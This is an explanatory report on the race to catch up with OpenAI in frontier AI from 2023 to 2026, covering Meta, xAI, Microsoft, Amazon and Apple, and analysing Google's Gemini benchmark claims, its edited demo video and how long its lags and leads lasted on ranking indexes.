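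Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by replacing people. In June 2025 he set up a new group under Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Meta then made very large offers to researchers at other companies, including one reportedly worth $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, which also put the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025. A hundred researchers at that price would cost $6.25 billion a year, less than 2% of that sum. A large company can afford such salaries if it believes that a few people will make its chips much more productive.

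Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. But Meta's models improved. It released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described Meta as still catching up. In August Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. By his account, Meta was among the top six companies about 14 months after Zuckerberg set up the new group.

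Meta's two attempts are useful to compare because its staff and management changed while its user data and reach stayed much the same. Its spending on chips also rose, so the new people do not account for all of the improvement. Part of Meta's gain on Google came from Google's delays.

xAI started with much less. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, when Google was already working on Gemini. It had no search index, no advertising records and no product with an established audience, although it could use posts from Musk's social network, X. Its founding team included researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, so it did not have to learn from scratch how to train a large model.

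Musk's main contribution was to obtain computing power unusually fast. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in a former factory in Memphis, which it says took 122 days. It ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, which drew complaints about pollution. Google, by contrast, could take years just to sign up a new data-centre supplier. xAI's Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, 23 months after the company was founded.

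xAI did not hold that position. None of the nine records on Epoch AI's index in the following year belonged to it. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, and more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok then left or lost their jobs, according to Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. All of Musk's co-founders had gone as well. Even so, xAI's models were ahead of Google's in Hill-Smith's comparison that August. Either the damage takes time to appear, or a lab with enough chips and a working training system can replace people faster than outsiders expect.

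### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Microsoft had OpenAI's models to sell, so it had less need to build its own. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection. The team's first large language model, MAI-1-preview, entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place in August 2025. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own, meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

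Microsoft also had trouble pooling its efforts. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher at the company, helped set up AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, because he thought that one researcher with a clever idea could no longer keep pace with well-organised competitors. Langford recalled in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that the group was often badly short of computing power, although Microsoft was one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. He knew of at least four separate efforts within the company to build the software for making models, three of which did not share their code with the rest of Microsoft's researchers.

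In September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Suleyman's much larger division. Langford agreed that this could in principle concentrate the company's work, but he said the division's leaders believed in making models larger and were hostile to research. He acknowledged their reasoning that larger models predict better and that the return on size is easier to forecast than the return on a new idea. Langford had lost an internal argument, but his account shows that two groups can still disagree about what to build after they are merged.

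Amazon owns the largest cloud business and designs its own AI chips. It formed a team to train large models in 2023 and announced its Nova models in December 2024. By then it had also committed $8 billion to Anthropic, whose Claude models it sells to its cloud customers. Amazon advertised the first Nova models as at least 75% cheaper than the best models of the same class on its cloud service. Competing on price suits Amazon because it already earns money from selling Claude, which is a better model.

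Apple had more cash than it could easily spend and more than two billion devices in use. In June 2024 it presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a much better version of its assistant, Siri, but in March 2025 it postponed the new Siri. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's own models, left for Meta in July 2025. Parekh recounts that Apple later replaced John Giannandrea, its head of AI, during what Bloomberg called the company's biggest personnel shake-up in decades. Apple then licensed Gemini from Google, as the AI newsletter crossentropyhq mentioned in March 2026, so it now depends on a competitor for the model, though it still controls what its customers see.

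### What the faster companies had in common

The table counts from when each company began the effort that led to its result. For Google, that is the merger. Counting from ChatGPT's launch instead would add about four and a half months. Google first led Chatbot Arena in August 2024, with a test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Company | Resources at the start | Start | Independent ranking reached | Months taken |
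|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs, search profits, two leading research groups | April 2023 | First on Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 16 |
| xAI | Musk's money, experienced founders, posts on X | March 2023 | First on Chatbot Arena, February 2025 | 23 |
| Meta | GPUs, advertising profits, a research lab, users' posts | June 2025 | Among the top six companies on Artificial Analysis, August 2026 | 14 |
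| Microsoft | A large cloud business, Bing, OpenAI's models, Inflection's staff | March 2024 | 13th on Chatbot Arena, August 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon | The largest cloud business, its own chips, shopping data | 2023 | Not among the companies ahead of Google, August 2026 | Top not reached |
| Apple | Cash, over two billion devices | June 2024 | Not among the companies ahead of Google, August 2026 | Top not reached |

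Google, xAI and Meta each devoted a very large number of chips to one family of models, and had or hired people who had trained large models before. Each also had a leader willing to overrule the rest of the company. At xAI and Meta this was the chief executive. At Google, Sundar Pichai ordered the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, and the co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement to work on Gemini.

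Money, customers and customer data were not enough to catch up with a leading lab. Apple had more devices in use than a new company could hope to match, and Amazon had purchase data on hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft had a search index, but xAI overtook it without one. Owning chips was not enough either, because Microsoft and Amazon used much of their computing power to serve customers and the labs they had invested in.

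Six companies are too few to show how much each resource contributed, and they were not all trying equally hard. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* listed five finalists in the race: Google, Meta, xAI, and the pairs Microsoft/OpenAI and Amazon/Anthropic. The pairings are reasonable from an investor's point of view, since Microsoft and Amazon profit when their partners' models lead. Paying another lab was much faster for them than building a leading model, which took even the quickest of the companies that did so more than a year.

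## Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 against GPT-4

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini 1.0, the first family of models from the merged Google DeepMind. It came in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro; and Nano, which was small enough to run on a phone. Google published test scores for all three, and Ultra's were mostly higher than GPT-4's. But Google did not release Ultra that day. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) explained in *Introducing Gemini* that it still needed safety checks and more training on human feedback. Google instead moved its Bard chatbot to Pro and gave developers access to Pro a week later.

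The public could not use Ultra until 8 February 2024, so for nine weeks only selected customers and testers could check Google's published win over GPT-4. A week after Ultra's release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was about as capable as Ultra and could take in far more text at once.

### Opposite results on the same exam

Google's best-known result came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which it had trailed GPT-4 by about eleven points in March 2023. According to *Gemini*, Google's technical report on the models, Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3% when each model worked through every question 32 times. When the models answered only once, after seeing five solved examples, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra scored 83.7%. The five-example test was the usual one, and Google's table uses it for most of the other companies' models.

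The 32-attempt method relies on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It works like this:

1. The model reasons through the same question 32 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. Software counts how many attempts ended in each answer.
3. If the most common answer has a large enough share of the 32, it becomes the final answer.
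4. If no answer has a large enough share, the software ignores all 32 attempts and uses the model's most probable answer without any written reasoning.

Google set the required share separately for each model, using MMLU questions outside the main test. Suppose it is 60%. If 26 of the 32 attempts (81%) end in B, B is the final answer. If 12 end in A, 11 in C and 9 in D, the leading answer has only 38%, so the software uses the direct answer instead.

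In an appendix, Google compared this method with two simpler ones. Adding the five-example scores gives four comparisons of the same two models:

| How the model answered | Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Once, with no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
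| The same, with the direct answer as a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

Ultra's lead comes entirely from the fallback in step 4, which added five points to its score and none to GPT-4's. Ultra got about 15% of the questions wrong with either simpler method, but only 10% wrong when Google combined them. The two methods must therefore have failed on different questions, and the level of agreement among the 32 attempts must have been a good indicator of which method was more likely to be right. For example, if Ultra used the fallback on a quarter of the questions, its direct answers to those questions must have been right 20 percentage points more often than the vote.

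The comparison is defensible because Google used the same procedure on both models and tuned the required share of matching answers for each. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% and GPT-4's 87.3% are therefore a reasonable measure of how much knowledge a developer could get out of each model with much more computing. The five-example test better measures what a model can do in one attempt, which is what chatbot users usually got in 2023.

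Google was less careful in its text than in its table. The text compared Ultra's 90.0% with a previous best of 86.4%, which was GPT-4's five-example score, so the lead looked like 3.6 points instead of 2.7. The claim that Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts also depended on the method. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimated expert performance at 89.8%. Ultra beat that by 0.2 points with 32 attempts but fell six points short with five examples.

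### Microsoft's reply

Six days after Google's announcement, Microsoft researchers used a more elaborate method to raise GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10%, just above Ultra's 90.04%. The difference is about eight questions on a test of roughly 14,000. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes the method, a version of Medprompt, which the researchers had developed for medical questions. Medprompt finds solved questions similar to the new one, shows them to the model with worked reasoning, asks the new question several times with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

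With five repetitions GPT-4 scored 89.1%, and with 20 it scored 89.56%. To beat Ultra, the researchers added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's own confidence to help choose the final answer. All of this took a couple of days. Outside developers could not yet repeat the confidence step, because OpenAI did not give them the confidence scores.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted GPT-4 to win, and it could not try its prompts on Ultra, which might also have scored higher with them. Microsoft's result is still good evidence that anyone willing to spend a few days on prompts could gain a lead of two or three points on MMLU.

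Microsoft's other results were worse for Google. Using simple prompts without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 68.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87.8% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, compared with the 53.2% and 74.4% Google had reported for Ultra. Google had compared Ultra partly with scores OpenAI published in March 2023, and OpenAI had been improving GPT-4 since then. Microsoft labelled the model in its MMLU chart as the November 2023 version, so some of the gains over GPT-4's earlier scores probably came from OpenAI's updates rather than from better prompts, though the reason would hardly matter to a customer.

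### The rest of Google's table

On the other text benchmarks, Google reported these scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 74.4 | 67.0 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 94.4 | 92.0 | 2.4 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 82.4 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
| Natural2Code | Python programs, new problems | 74.9 | 73.9 | 1.0 |
| WMT23 | Translation | 74.4 | 73.8 | 0.6 |
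| BIG-Bench-Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 83.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.2 | 52.9 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 87.8 | 95.3 | −7.5 |

Most of the leads are too small to mean much. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and Ultra solved about 15 more than GPT-4. On recent problems from the American Mathematical Competitions, which were less likely to be in either model's training data, Ultra solved 32% of 150 and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of three problems.

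The test conditions also differed between the two models. On GSM8K, Google took the most common of 32 answers from Ultra, but its table lists a different procedure for GPT-4. On DROP, Google varied the number of solved examples in Ultra's prompts and used OpenAI's published GPT-4 score, which was based on three examples.

Coding looks like the exception, but HumanEval contains only 164 problems, and Ultra solved about 12 more of them than GPT-4. A model with a 70% chance of solving each problem would typically score 3.6 points higher or lower by chance. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so solutions could easily have ended up in training data. On Natural2Code, which Google wrote itself to avoid that problem, Ultra led by only one point.

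Ultra clearly lost to GPT-4 on only one test in the table, HellaSwag, and that result may have had more to do with training data than with ability. After Google trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on website extracts that matched HellaSwag's training set, it scored 96.0% on a version of the test with one solved example. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on that version. A very small amount of closely related text can therefore raise a score by several points, and a company with such text in its pre-training data will look better than one that has removed it. Google concluded that the field needed new tests with no leaked material. It also dropped the LAMBADA benchmark after finding signs of leakage in its own data.

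GPT-4's 95.3% on HellaSwag may overstate its common sense, and Google's wins on older public tests may overstate Gemini's abilities too.

Google's total of 30 wins out of 32 covers much more than text, which makes it sound more decisive than these results. Ten of the wins came from 12 text benchmarks. The other 20 came from image, video and speech benchmarks, where Google compared Ultra with the best earlier result from any model, including some of its own. On two of the nine image tests, an older Google model tuned for the test scored higher than Ultra, but Google did not consider this a fair comparison.

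Google reported that Ultra beat GPT-4 by more than five points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. That figure again compared the most common of 32 answers from Ultra with a single answer from GPT-4. With one answer each, Ultra led 59.4% to 56.8%. It was well ahead on engineering questions but well behind on science.

Google had a more convincing advantage in languages other than English. Ultra scored 79.0% on school mathematics problems in several languages, against 74.5% for GPT-4. It was also better at translating out of English, although GPT-4 was slightly better at translating into English.

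### What outsiders found when they tested Gemini Pro

Anyone who tried Gemini in December 2023 was using Pro, which was well behind GPT-4 by Google's own figures. It scored 71.8% on the five-example MMLU test, 14.6 points below GPT-4 and only 1.8 above GPT-3.5. PaLM 2, Google's previous best model, had scored 78.4%. Pro was much cheaper to run than Google's largest models, and The Decoder described it as the competitor to GPT-3.5.

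Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether it had beaten even that. They ran Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on ten datasets, gave all the models the same prompts and published their code and results. The tasks included answering factual questions, solving mathematics problems, translating, writing programs and following instructions on websites. Gemini Pro came out slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on every task and far behind GPT-4 Turbo. The MMLU scores show how Google's order changed:

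| Model | Google's table | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 80.5% |

The OpenAI models in the two columns differ slightly, since Carnegie Mellon used the newer Turbo versions. But Gemini Pro's score fell by 6.6 points between the two tests, more than twice Ultra's disputed lead over GPT-4. The researchers traced some of Pro's errors to arithmetic with long numbers and to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Google's content filters also blocked some answers, which counted against the model even if it could have answered correctly. Gemini Pro trailed GPT-4 by about 15 points in both tests.

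Google disputed the finding. In a reply carried by AIPressRoom, a spokesperson said that Google's own research showed Pro performing better than GPT-3.5, and that Ultra had scored higher than GPT-4. The Carnegie Mellon researchers could not test the second claim because Google had not released Ultra. Their study is therefore strong evidence about what Google's customers had in December 2023, but it does not show how good Google's best model was.

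Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, they compared answers from the public versions of Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and six open models on about 230 handwritten test cases. They judged Gemini Pro far inferior to GPT-4 in text and code, though better than the open models. In mathematics, Gemini Pro often picked the right theorem and then made a calculation error. It could accurately describe how to make a chemical compound but often failed to recognise that the compound was dangerous, while GPT-4 gave a warning.

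The people ranking the answers preferred Gemini Pro for translation, because it conveyed the meaning of idioms that GPT-4 translated word for word. The study cannot measure the size of any difference, because it used so few cases and relied on human rankings. But the Carnegie Mellon researchers also found Gemini Pro strong at producing text in languages other than English, and both findings fit Google's results for Ultra. Outsiders came closer to confirming this multilingual advantage than any other that Google reported.

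### The edited demonstration video

Most people who heard about Gemini in December 2023 saw a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" rather than a benchmark table. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. In it, someone draws pictures, moves objects and gestures in front of a camera while talking, and Gemini seems to watch and reply aloud immediately.

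In the video's description, Google admitted that it had reduced the delay before each reply and shortened the answers, but did not mention that Gemini had received no video or speech as input. After Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked about the video, Google said it had made the demonstration "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text" (Deseret News, 2023).

The written prompts also gave Gemini more help than viewers could see. Gizmodo's *Google Definitely Had Its ‘Hands-On’ That Gemini AI Demo* pointed out that the real prompts, which Google had published in a blog post for developers, differed from those in the video. In the video, a hand silently forms the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. In the real test, Google's staff showed the model pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and added the hint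 that it was a game.

Sissie Hsiao, who ran Bard, defended the video at a conference as "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Android Authority reported that Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said his team had given the model a series of images and text and asked it to respond. Both statements are compatible with what Google told Bloomberg, since the answers did come from Gemini. But Google had shown only that Gemini could answer written questions about chosen photographs, which is much easier than following a live scene without prompting.

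The episode made reporters more suspicious of Google's next launch. When Vinyals presented videos of Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, journalists asked whether they were typical. According to Fortune (2024), he implied that Google might have chosen them over less successful attempts. He also said the new model made things up about as often as its predecessors, but gave no error rate.

### Gemini Ultra in public use

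On 8 February 2024, Google renamed Bard "Gemini" and began selling access to Ultra as Gemini Advanced for $19.99 a month. Hsiao (*Bard becomes Gemini*, 2024) wrote that outside raters in blind tests preferred Gemini Advanced to the leading alternatives, but she gave no figures and did not name the other chatbots. Liedtke (*Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini*, 2024) reported that Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella each insisted that his own company's technology was the best.

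Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about using AI, tried Ultra before its release. He wrote in One Useful Thing's *Google's Gemini Advanced* that he had used it for more than a month and took no money from AI companies. He called his comments "tasting notes" because he thought benchmarks could mislead. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?* quotes his main conclusion that Ultra was "clearly a GPT-4 class model", though not obviously better than GPT-4. Mollick considered this a real achievement for Google because he thought no other model had come particularly close to GPT-4 before then.

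The journalist Timothy B. Lee was less impressed. In Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced*, he gave Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT a series of everyday tasks and found none on which Gemini clearly did better. Gemini said that a pound of bricks weighs the same as two pounds of feathers, apparently because it had learned the familiar riddle about one pound of each. It got a hand-drawn seesaw problem wrong all four times, while ChatGPT got it right every time. Lee also planted about a dozen mistakes in an article and asked both chatbots to proofread it. ChatGPT usually caught three to five, and Gemini one or two.

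Lee acknowledged that a handful of tasks chosen by one user cannot settle which model is better. Some of the riddles were also a poor test of general ability. They had circulated online in early 2023 because GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so OpenAI had had a year to notice these failures and correct them through training. If that explains part of ChatGPT's advantage, Google would have had trouble buying the same advantage, because OpenAI had spent that year watching millions of people find its models' weak points, while hardly anyone outside Google had used Ultra. The results of the proofreading and seesaw tests are harder to explain this way because Lee made up the material himself.

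Mollick and Lee disagree less than it seems. Mollick was asking whether Ultra was in the same class as GPT-4, and Lee was asking whether a subscriber should switch. A model can be in GPT-4's class without giving subscribers a reason to switch.

### What Gemini 1.5 added

Gemini 1.5 Pro's larger context window gave Google an advantage that did not depend on how tests were scored. A context window is the amount of text and other material a model can consider at one time. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,768 tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023, could handle 128,000. Willison noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro would have the same limit as GPT-4 Turbo in general release, but that selected users could try a version with one million tokens, and Google's researchers had tested ten million. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or an hour of video.

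Long context windows are hard to build because a transformer compares each position in the text with the others, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 32,768 tokens to a million makes the text about 30 times longer and requires more than 900 times as many comparisons. The model also has to find the relevant passage in a longer text. Google had tested this for Gemini 1.0 by placing a piece of information at the start of a long filler text and asking for it at the end, and Ultra found it 98% of the time.

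With a shorter window, a developer who wants answers about a long document has to split it up, search for the passages that look relevant and give the model only those. This works well if the answer is in one place, but it often fails if the answer depends on details scattered through a novel or a large computer program, because the search may miss some of them. A model with a million-token window can read the whole text. In one of Google's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro received a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and learned to translate into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

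Gemini 1.5 could search a large collection of material within its context window but, as Fortune pointed out, did not retain it for later conversations. A longer window also doesn't help with MMLU, whose questions are usually a few lines long. The window gave Google a lead only in tasks with long inputs, and at first only selected users had access to it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also showed how fast Google was now moving. Google announced the mixture-of-experts model seven days after Ultra went on sale, and said it matched Ultra while needing less computing power. Google had spent two months preparing Ultra for the public, and its own researchers had nearly made it obsolete by the time customers could pay for it.

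### How many months behind GPT-4

Google took this many months to reach each kind of catching up, counted from three starting dates:

| Achievement | Date | Months since GPT-4's release | Months since ChatGPT's launch | Months since GPT-4 finished training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark win | December 2023 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Public release of a model in GPT-4's class | February 2024 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
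| First place in users' votes on Chatbot Arena | August 2024 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| As many users as ChatGPT | Not by October 2026 | Over 42 | Over 46 | About 50 |

Neither Ultra nor the first release of Gemini 1.5 gave Google an overall lead, so neither release date marks a catch-up by the strictest standard, which requires taking the lead and keeping it.

The second row is the fairest for a claim about released products, but it favors Google. Ultra was close to the GPT-4 of March 2023, but parity between released products means matching what the leader offers at the time. By February 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4 Turbo, and Microsoft's results suggest that this model was well ahead of Ultra in mathematics and programming.

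Google's lag is even more sensitive to the choice of test. Ultra scored 83.7% on the five-example MMLU test. GPT-4 had been the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which put Google almost eleven months behind. When the same models were tested with 32 attempts and the fallback, Ultra was ahead, so Google had no lag.

Google's public lag also shrank by only a little over a month between December and February, even though Ultra was a much better model than Pro. At its release, Pro roughly matched what ChatGPT had offered at its launch twelve months before. OpenAI had made a similar jump, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, within four months of that launch, so Google was still almost a year behind when it released Ultra.

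These results are also a rough test of how much Google's computing power helped. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Ultra used about 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, that should improve a model's predictions by only about 4%, so a near tie on exams is not surprising. The estimate for Ultra is rough, and Google also trained the model on audio and video, so the comparison cannot show whether Google used its chips less efficiently than OpenAI. But a small gain from the extra compute also fits the evidence from early users, who found that Google's chatbot still fell for old riddles.

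OpenAI continued to develop new models during this time. Altman said in November 2023 that the company was working on GPT-5, and it released GPT-4o in May 2024, three months after Gemini Ultra went on sale.

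## How long the gap lasted, release by release

After Gemini Ultra, Google went from well behind to first place and back more than once. On the two main indexes that combine many tests, its longest lead lasted about nine weeks, and between leads it fell up to eight months behind. By the summer of 2026, the leader was often Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

### Measuring lag with scores and dates

A follower's lag is the time since a competitor first released a model that scored at least as high as the follower's best model. The scores must come from a scale that still works after several years, which rules out a single test because new models eventually answer nearly every question on it correctly.

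Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is, and puts both on one scale, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

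On 13 August 2026 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157.1. The first competing model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scored 158.6. That put Google 161 days, or 5.3 months, behind. On 12 August, Google's best model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 154.6. OpenAI had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so Google was eight months behind. A follower's lag grows daily between its own releases, even if its competitors release nothing.

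The result is approximate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3.7 Flash's score runs from 155.2 to 159.6. Even if the competitors' scores were exactly right, Google could have been anywhere from 3.7 months behind, at the top of that range, to 6.2 months behind, at the bottom.

The lag also depends on which lab Google is compared with. Anthropic had the highest score that August, 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, but it had only passed Gemini 3.7 Flash's level on 28 May, with Claude Opus 4.8. Google was thus two and a half months behind Anthropic and more than five behind OpenAI, which had reached that level earlier but had improved more slowly than Anthropic since.

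### Why one model can hold several ranks

Newspapers more often quote the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, whose current version combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. These four categories have equal weight, so a four-point gain in one raises the total by one point. A one-point lead can easily come from how the tests are graded. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading software in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but the score of one Meta model rose by 2.7.

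Changes to the tests matter more. In January 2026 a new version of the index lowered the top scores from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had tied for first on the old version, according to Aigazine. On the new one, GPT-5.2 was first and Gemini 3 Pro third, though neither model had changed.

The same thing happened to Gemini 4 Argon in October. It had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, but four weeks later, on version 5, Argon had 50 and Astra 57.

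In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make it harder for labs to train for its index. The changes also shifted the index towards long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, where Google was weak. Some of Google's decline in the index during 2026 therefore reflects changes in what the index measured. Epoch AI also revises its scores. An earlier Epoch AI dataset put Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, but its September 2026 data put Gemini 3 Pro slightly below.

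Even on a single list, people count places differently. Kan and colleagues put Gemini eighth or ninth in early August 2026 "depending on how you count". FutureSearch found Google's best entries outside the top 15, because the index lists a model separately for each setting of how long it reasons, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models filled several rows each. In early September Fortune (2026) put the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash tenth. A day later Artificial Analysis ranked companies instead of models, and Google came seventh.

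Neither index deals well with models that few people can use. Artificial Analysis ranks models available only to selected users, which makes the follower's lag look shorter than it is for customers. A model that nobody outside the company has scored makes its owner look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partners of Anthropic were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software faults before its announcement in April 2026. Yet OpenAI led Epoch AI's index until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Google may have been further behind Anthropic that spring than any score showed. Google also has unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scores overstate or understate the gap on average.

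### Two short leads in 2025

Google had nearly closed the gap with GPT-4's successors by the autumn of 2024. That September, OpenAI moved ahead again by releasing the first of its o1 models, which worked through a problem at length before answering. Google then had the highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index among those that didn't work this way, but o1 scored well above them.

The table gives Google's lag on that index just before and just after four later releases:

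| Google's release | Lag the day before | Lag on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 6.5 months | None (first) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7.1 months | None (first) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August 2026 | 8.0 months | 5.3 months |

Google went from more than six months behind to first place with a single release, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Algorithmic Bridge called it the best model in the world and said that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer had a chance. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index after 16 days.

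Google did better in users' votes than on tests. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place on Chatbot Arena's main text ranking on 27 May 2025, with 1,446 points to o3's 1,435. It was first again on 30 September, seven points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. The points work like chess ratings, so an 11-point lead means that voters would pick Gemini over o3 about 51.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore popular with voters for much longer than it led on tests, but few individual users would have noticed a lead that small.

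Gemini 3 Pro was a bigger step, putting Google's models above every GPT model on the Artificial Analysis index for the first time (Praas, Ríos and Balland, 2025, *Google is back on top*). A week later Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, recalled that even a former Google chief executive had said the company was behind. Gemini 3 Pro prompted OpenAI's "code red". On Epoch AI's index, Google's lead ended after 23 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro.

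GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no later model led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each model leading for a median of about seven weeks. Many of those changes were from one OpenAI model to the next, so OpenAI as a company led for much longer. Between 12 September 2024 and 1 September 2026, OpenAI was first for 596 days, Anthropic for 84 and Google for 39.

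### The three-way tie of April 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Google its longest lead on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 57 in February 2026, four points more than Claude Opus 4.6 and six more than GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* ranks it third at its release, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it was seventh for coding on Chatbot Arena.

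In March the three best-known rankings each had a different leader. Google was just ahead on Artificial Analysis and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic led Chatbot Arena with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481, according to Stanford HAI (2026). With a 22-point gap, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

The Chinese business site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) describes a three-way tie for first place in April between Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tie was partly due to rounding, as Claude had 57.3, Gemini 57.2 and GPT-5.4 56.8 in figures that MEO Advisors collected in June (*AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). It lasted a week, from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April until OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about three points more. By then, Google had been first or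 joint first for nine weeks.

### The cancelled model and the return

Google then released no new flagship model for more than seven months. Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. FutureSearch reported that Google scrapped and rebuilt the base model after it did badly at coding. Kan and colleagues wrote in August that Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, and that they had heard it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. If the rumour was right, the model would have scored almost five points lower on Epoch AI's index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google was already selling, so Google had little reason to release it.

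Instead, Google released four of its cheaper Flash models in 106 days. These kept Google in the rankings but nowhere near the top. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI group, wrote "gemini who?" on X after Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September.

On 30 September Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis called Google one of the top three labs again because Argon's 53 points matched GPT-6 Astra's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led in February with 57 points, but it scored only 30 on the version of the index in use by September. Argon still ranked eighth of the 223 rows in the full list in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, because several settings of competing models ranked above it.

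Customers could use Argon from 13 October. Astra and the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 were both on the index by 4 September, so Google trailed by at least five and a half weeks on released models.

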